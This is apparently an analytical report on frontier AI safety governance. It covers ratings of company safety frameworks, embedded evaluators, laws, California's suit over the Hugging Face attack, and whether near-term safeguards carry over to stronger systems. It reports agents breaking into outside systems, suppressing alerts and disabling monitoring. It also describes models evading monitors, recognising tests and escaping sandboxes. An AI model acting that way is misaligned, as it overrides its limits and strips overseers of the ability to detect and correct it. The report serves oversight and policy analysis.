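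No company scored above 10% on looking for unknown risks. Most frameworks list two to four kinds of danger, such as hacking and biological weapons, and set up tests for those. Someone reading such a list might not think to check whether a thousand agents could build their own message board and help one another cheat.

The companies did equally badly on measurable standards for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Stelling and colleagues write that no company specifies such a standard, but xAI's limit of 1 answer per 20 restricted requests looks very much like one. The low score therefore probably depends on a judgement about what counts as a measurable standard. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute individual ones.

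### Do the ratings measure writing or conduct?

One objection to these scores is that a company can raise its own by improving its written framework without changing its practices. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed in its framework to share test results. Companies can also change their commitments after being scored. Anthropic shared the top score, 50%, for its commitment to halt development if its protections proved inadequate, then dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

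Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that breaks its commitments. They also check only whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. They argue that companies should document these practices publicly because laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. If a framework taken at face value describes inadequate risk management, outsiders have no good reason to assume that the company's actual practice is better.

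This is a fair defence of scoring documents, as long as readers don't treat the score as a measure of safety. A framework that doesn't specify who can stop a release is defective, because staff may not know either. But a company that scores 34% isn't necessarily less likely to cause a disaster than one that scores 20%.

The Future of Life Institute can answer the objection more directly because it also considers benchmark results, incidents, news investigations and whistleblowers' experiences. This changes the ranking, as Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in the study of frameworks, partly because it describes its threat scenarios in more detail, but comes well behind in the index. The institute still concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

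The incidents of summer 2026 don't settle whether the ratings predict conduct. The two companies that lead both ratings disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations, which could mean that good documentation prevents little. But Anthropic found its cases by checking its own records and then published them, and a company that never checked would have had nothing to disclose. Marking companies down for each disclosed incident would reward those that didn't check their records.

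### Testers who need an invitation

All 12 companies in the study of frameworks scored 0% on the criterion of committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Evaluators therefore have to rely on whatever each developer agrees to.

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that it has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and mostly tests for national security risks. CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is a different role from independent evaluator. Its findings may reach the public only through the company it tested, as its favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards did.

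Britain's AISI gets some models before release and can test them with safety classifiers switched off. It publishes many of its findings, including unflattering ones about OpenAI's models and about its own mistakes. But it too depends on developers' cooperation. A developer can change its safeguards after AISI's tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and then pass on accurate results that apply to the earlier version.

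METR has no official status, but it has sometimes had more access than a tester normally gets. For a review of a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on this private evidence, so that readers know which ones they can't check.

Time also limits outside evaluations. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator who finds something odd near the end can report it but won't have time to investigate it.

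The Safety Index's experts object that some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offer to pay their outside testers. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier for it to turn down a bad offer. But even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may wonder whether it will get access to the next model, and this can affect how it words its findings even if nobody threatens it.

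Even generous access to a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo proposes putting evaluators inside the company, but it has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to be one of them.

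### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". The two companies have since kept their promises to very different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

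The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. METR keeps this team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

These terms are better than those Anthropic seems to have wanted at first. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

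OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations for pilots with narrower subjects.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
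| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to versions of the model and records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no public results about models that are only for internal use |
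| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. This matters because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, though not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

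A further rule covers conversations. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but the engineer's remark may be of little use unless Apollo is allowed to see a record that the monitor was off.

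In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

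Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of the four organisations but concludes that their access is "nothing like employee level". He adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more. The three have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point.

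Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well improve OpenAI's monitoring, but it studies models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which is closer to consulting than to assessment.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its examiners, negotiate what they see and end the arrangement, at least until a law prevents it.

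METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research shows the value and limits of Anthropic's approach. It gives readers a source other than Anthropic, but because much of its best evidence is redacted, they have to take METR's word for what that evidence shows.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to confirm or refute. It also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. The method would suit a claim such as "our monitor alerts staff within 30 minutes" well, since an evaluator could set off the monitor and time the response, but it would not suit a general claim such as "our safeguards are sufficient".

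Anthropic's policy proposal on embedded evaluators is due by 15 December, and Amodei wants legislation. Evaluators would depend much less on the developer's goodwill if a law specified their access and gave someone other than the developer the power to appoint them.

### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require developers to document and report what they do, but leave them largely free to decide how well they do it.

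| Measure | Main requirements for frontier developers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, including by attacking them; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; fines due to become possible in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that also covers internal use; report regularly on catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
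| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries | Signed on 6 July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Maintain internal controls and work with outside auditors or evaluators | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary |

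The EU's rules deal most directly with agent evaluation and jailbreak defence, since they require developers to test their models adversarially. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The code doesn't spell out what counts as adequate in practice, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about whether three days is enough.

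California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The rule gives some force to documents that used to be voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A commitment to test every model monthly is easy to break, so a company might instead promise to test "as appropriate", which is almost impossible to violate. The low scores for vague wording suggest that this could become a serious weakness.

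Illinois will go further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors. But an auditor who checks compliance can confirm that a company followed its procedure without establishing that the procedure works. For example, a company might promise to red-team each classifier for 40 hours and keep perfect records of the work, even if an expert could break the classifier in 50. AVERI, an auditing organisation that supported the bill, argues that auditors need deep and secure access to private information for their audits to be credible.

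None of these laws sets a minimum standard for jailbreak resistance, or requires a developer to run a threat intelligence team or publish whom it bans. There is no comparable federal statute. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June that brought an executive order, a bipartisan draft bill called the Great American AI Act and OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework.

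The White House accord partly fills this gap for the six companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It introduced outside assessment 15 months before the Illinois audits begin, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's statement that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. But the accord is so loosely worded that these pilot assessments can satisfy it while falling short of the access Altman had offered 17 days before the signing.

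### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint is based on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents.

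OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has found. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Other developers have had similar incidents, but this doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls. The allegations remain unproven.

The financial penalties may matter less than the orders Bonta wants. Bonk (2026) reports penalties of $2,500 per violation in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking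 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents, which no voluntary evaluator can do. If the case reaches that stage, the court may learn what OpenAI's staff knew in the weeks before the attack, when they had already seen warning signs.

However, the case could lead other developers to publish less, because Bonta supports his argument partly with OpenAI's own disclosures. These include an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because staying silent would then also carry a legal risk.

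### Which claims in threat reports can outsiders check?

Threat reports get less outside scrutiny than agent tests or jailbreak defences. Anyone with access to a model can try to repeat a jailbreak, but only the developer has the conversations behind a threat report. Outsiders can check more of a report if the misuse left traces outside the developer's systems.

| Claim | Where an outsider could look |
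|---|---|
| A propaganda campaign ran fake sites or placed articles | The sites, the articles and registration records |
| An attacker used particular malware or servers | Published indicators of compromise, compared with a network's own logs |
| An attacker broke into an organisation | The victim, if its name is public or it comes forward |
| A government was behind the activity | Findings by other companies, researchers and intelligence agencies |
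| The model did most of the work | The developer's logs |
| The developer banned everyone involved | The developer's logs, and perhaps those of a rival that the attackers moved to |

Influence campaigns are the easiest to check because they are meant to be seen. For example, OpenAI confirmed the school event in Peru with a publicly available news report. A journalist could also contact the outlets that published articles by the seven invented reporters.

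Outsiders can usually check only part of what a developer reports about a cyberattack. If a drone manufacturer found in its logs one of the published indicators for the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, it would have good evidence that the group had reached its network. It could not tell from the indicator whether AI agents or a person had rebuilt the malware, though the agents' role was Anthropic's most important finding.

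The GTG-1002 case is harder to check. Anthropic did not name the organisations that the Chinese group targeted, so outsiders can't easily ask them what happened. Even the victims could not confirm how much of the work Claude did. They might infer from a high rate of requests that software was attacking them, but not that it was an AI agent, because criminals automated attacks long before they had such agents. Anthropic has reason to be careful, since its reputation suffers if others expose a mistake, but it also benefits if readers believe that its models are powerful and its investigators effective.

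The new embedded evaluators don't solve this problem. OpenAI's pilots cover alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. METR has much broader access at Anthropic, but it can't see customer data, and customers' conversations are the main evidence in a threat report. METR could examine the team's procedures and perhaps its statistics, but it couldn't confirm that a particular user wrote what Anthropic attributes to them.

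Developers could let an auditor, bound to secrecy, compare a random sample of case files with the published claims. If the auditor read 30 files and found no exaggeration, the true share of exaggerated cases would probably be below 10%. The audit would expose some customers' conversations to one more reader, so the auditor would need strict rules and perhaps redacted names. The sample would contain only cases the investigators had found, so the auditor could learn whether the company describes its successes accurately but not how many attackers it has missed.

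## Whether near-term work prepares developers for stronger systems

Developers defend near-term safety work partly as preparation for much more capable systems. None of them sets this out as a formal argument, but their publications suggest one with four premises:

1. Present harms are early forms of the harms that stronger systems could cause.
2. Developers can extend the defences that work now to those systems.
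3. Tests will warn developers in time to do so.
4. Near-term work does not crowd out research on problems that only stronger systems will have.

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable models in stages and learns from each before releasing the next. In a 2025 statement of its safety philosophy, the company argued that AI progress is continuous rather than a single sudden leap, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

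Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on a similar assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They expect no large, sudden jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Without this assumption, passing tests on today's models might be very weak evidence that a protection will work on the next ones.

Anthropic applies the argument to biological weapons in the "Expectations as AI capabilities advance" section of its Roadmap. Its current protections are meant for models that could help people with basic technical training. If a model could help expert-backed teams cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic would apply at least equally strong protections to a wider range of uses.

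### Do present harms resemble later ones?

Of the threats developers study now, human misuse most closely resembles what they would face with stronger systems. A thief who uses an agent to rob 20 companies today might use a better one to rob 200, but he would still want money and need victims. Investigators' knowledge of how criminals hide, share accounts and return after a ban should therefore remain useful.

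Harm that no user intended is harder to extrapolate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as an early form of something much worse. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

More capable systems may behave differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left thousands of messages that investigators could read. A system that understood its overseers better might behave well until it had a chance to do something they could not reverse, so its developer would have no small incidents to learn from.

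Amodei accepts that some models are too weak for developers to learn much from them about later ones. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like trying to understand human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can act, deceive and cheat, so he considers them a "gold mine" of insight. He is probably right that they are much better subjects, but today's agents may also be too weak for developers to learn much about the systems that worry him most.

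Some possible harms have no present-day form. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects competition to push people into giving AI systems more and more authority, even if developers solve alignment. To avoid falling behind, for example, every large retailer might let agents set prices, choose suppliers and hire staff. People could then gradually lose control of the industry without any jailbreak, threat actor or disobedient agent for a threat intelligence team to investigate.

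Developers can reply that an early harm can be worth studying even if it doesn't exactly match the later one. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack, it found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for probing forbidden systems. It would want to correct that fault whatever form a stronger agent's misconduct took.

### When the agent is the source of the risk

Most jailbreak defences assume that a harmful person is trying to use a mostly obedient model. If the agent itself is the source of the risk, some of these defences fail because there is no harmful user to stop, though others still work.

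| Defence | Against a harmful user | Against harm that only the agent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Keep out known threat actors | No effect, because the user has done nothing wrong |
| Classifier on requests | Blocks forbidden requests | Little effect, because the request is harmless |
| Classifier on answers and actions | Blocks harmful help | Can block a harmful action, unless the agent disguises it |
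| Sandbox | Limits what a misused agent can reach | Limits what the agent can reach, until it finds a way out |
| Stored records | Let investigators reconstruct the misuse | Useful if the agent can't alter them |

During training, there may be no user whose requests can be filtered. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage because it is not yet certain enough of a model's alignment to rely on it fully to prevent harm. Once employees and customers start using the model, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

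Monitoring is the strongest evidence that near-term methods can be extended. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that a second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. This closely resembles using a low-compute classifier, then a higher-compute one, then a human investigator, except that it monitors Anthropic's own agents.

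The figures show that a developer can run such a system at scale, but not how many harmful actions it missed or how many of the 21,000 blocked decisions were harmless.

An agent may also be harder to guard against than a user. A user who wants to evade a classifier has to guess how it works, and risks a ban with every attempt. An agent may learn to evade a monitor during training, without anyone intending it, if the actions that earn rewards are the ones the monitor doesn't catch. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom. A monitor that works well on today's agents could therefore become less effective just as developers come to depend on it more.

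OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards so that a failure in one need not be a disaster. That helps if the layers fail independently. But an agent capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at hiding from a monitor, and some agents inside OpenAI had already been able to suppress alerts.

Even against human attackers, Anthropic commits only to maintaining the rigour of its protections and working to extend them, and writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness".

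### Will the tests give enough warning?

A test gives useful warning only if the developer can build the safeguard before the model reaches the dangerous level. If a score doubles every d days, the time available is:

warning time = d × log₂(dangerous score ÷ current score)

Suppose a model scores a quarter of the level its developer considers dangerous. If its score doubles every 89 days, the doubling time METR calculated for the time horizons of recent models, the model will reach that level in 178 days. If AI speeds up research enough to halve the doubling time, the model will reach it in 89 days. A safeguard that takes four months to build would be ready in time in the first case and a month late in the second.

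The assumption of approximate continuity does not guarantee developers enough time to prepare for stronger systems. Shah and colleagues assume that progress will be gradual relative to inputs rather than calendar time, and they accept that automated research could make those inputs grow quickly. Capabilities could then rise smoothly with research effort and still leave a safety team only a few weeks.

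Developers have built some safeguards in a few weeks. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. It took about two months to replace Fable 5's crude biology filter with one that let most harmless questions through. Both jobs were fairly narrow, and the engineers already knew what to block. Anthropic gave itself at least eight months for its "eyes on everything" goal of recording and searching all critical AI development work.

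New tests can take even longer. METR introduced one set of time-horizon tasks in January 2026 and published its next large update in November, about 295 days later. At a doubling time of 89 to 109 days, time horizons would grow six- to tenfold in that time. Evaluators who start building a test in January therefore have to make it hard enough for models far more capable than any they can try it on.

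When OpenAI first warned of critical cyber abilities in Astra, employees were already using the model. The company still had time to strengthen its safeguards before release, but the warning would have come too late if the model had done serious damage during training.

The best reply is that developers can set their thresholds low and slow down when a model reaches one, which gives them time if safeguards take longer than expected. The argument then depends on developers' willingness to delay, which is more a matter of incentives than of testing. It also works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test, and for misconduct that an agent doesn't hide when it recognises a test.

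### Does near-term work crowd out the rest?

Near-term work has advantages when competing with longer-term research for resources. Customers complain about false positives, governments complain about jailbreaks, and a team that bans hackers can count the accounts it has closed. A researcher working on how to supervise a system smarter than she is may have nothing to show for two years. She might also be able to repair a failing classifier this month, which would give her employer a reason to reassign her.

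The most relevant figures come from Anthropic, which devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it classed work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work. BusinessToday notes that computing power is also an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends mostly on people.

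The 6% is not broken down into near-term safety and longer-range research, so it can't directly confirm or refute the crowding-out objection. But it suggests that the two compete for a small share. If Anthropic moved a tenth of the remaining 94% to safety, the safety total would more than double without taking anything from jailbreak defence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company expects its numbers would shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Competition between companies may therefore limit long-range research much more than classifiers do.

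There is less evidence about staff. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected 5–10% of employees to work on security and related tasks, but this was a plan, and it did not cover alignment research. No large developer seems to publish how its safety staff or spending is divided between near-term and longer-range work. There is also no standard method for such counts, so two companies could label the same project differently.

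Anthropic postponed one of its "moonshot" security projects so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. The company had a good reason, but this was a clear case of near-term work crowding out longer-term work. In October it retired the goal of upholding Claude's Constitution, which left alignment as the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which goals would be most effective, and the "eyes on everything" goal covers part of alignment. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave no company better than a D+ for existential safety, but the low grades could reflect the difficulty of the problem as well as neglect.

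The probes in Anthropic's jailbreak defences read a model's internal activations, and researchers hope to use similar tools to detect deception. In this case, a commercial need for filters that use little compute led to experience with a technique that may matter more later.

Researchers who have left the companies mostly complain more broadly that the race for capability crowds out safety work of every kind. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman systems. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

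Two former Anthropic employees made similar complaints in 2026. Joe Benton, who left its safety team, said companies were "underinvesting in safety", and Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Coxon also accused them of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Their statements include no figures that an outsider could compare with the 6%.

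A related worry is that some work is wrongly counted as safety work, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. Ren and others then built MASK, the honesty test that xAI uses, to measure a model's honesty separately from its knowledge. This concern mostly doesn't apply to jailbreak defence. AISI found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break, so a developer that wants stronger safeguards has to work on them specifically.

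### Safety cases before training continues

Developers who use iterative deployment expect to learn most about a model when they release it. The Hugging Face attack happened before any release, so OpenAI needed a way to find serious problems earlier.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Google DeepMind already reviews this kind of structured argument before some releases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed applying them before deployment, with developers explaining why a system is safe enough to develop.

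A safety case for a training run might claim that its agents will not damage outside systems. The developer could support this with evidence for three narrower claims: the agents have no route to the internet, a monitor would stop them if they found one, and the training does not reward break-ins. In July all three claims would have failed for OpenAI's agents, because a shared internal service gave them a route out, nobody stopped them in time, and training had sometimes rewarded break-ins. This is easy to see in hindsight, but writing the claims down beforehand would at least have given the developer a reason to check them.

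OpenAI's guidelines cover the same ground in more detail. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they ask developers to:

- clean training data and penalise models that exploit their test environments
- track how often models recognise a test, and set levels at which training must stop
- keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, so that training does not teach it to conceal bad intentions
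- attack every service the model could touch, including internet caches, using versions of the model from the run itself
- store transcripts where nobody can edit them, and pause a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alert.

These measures concern the agent's own conduct, so they fill many of the gaps that user filters leave. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This weakens the case for iterative deployment, since lessons from one model carry over less well if each new level of capability brings surprises.

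By November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and said that its new requirements were slowing releases. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders still can't see how weak the evidence would have to be for OpenAI to stop a run.

### The call to slow the pace

Amodei's September essay changed the developers' case more directly. He concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow capability growth so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer.

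He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination between developers in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if used well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for, including better operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models).

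Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. OpenAI had also written that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" (BusinessToday, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). But according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Alberto also notes that some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing, while others thought it asked for far too little.

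In his November sequel, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

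In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He disagrees with Amodei about whether good operations and moderate caution will still be enough for much stronger systems, and success with current models can't settle that.

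The size of the slowdown is also in dispute. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He calls the shorter wait a first step and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 km/h when the driver should stop.

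Häggström supposes that rapid self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, which at least approaches the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because Anthropic could continue its research with older models while it waited.

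Reuters reports that the longer delay before Anthropic trains its next model let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic does not say how serious these were. But if extra time and staff uncovered that many, the company's near-term work had too little of both.

A fixed wait gives engineers the same number of days however much work remains. OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits would instead require a developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass each limit. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to InfoCom. This requirement would hold a model back until the problem was solved, if developers could agree on how to measure it.
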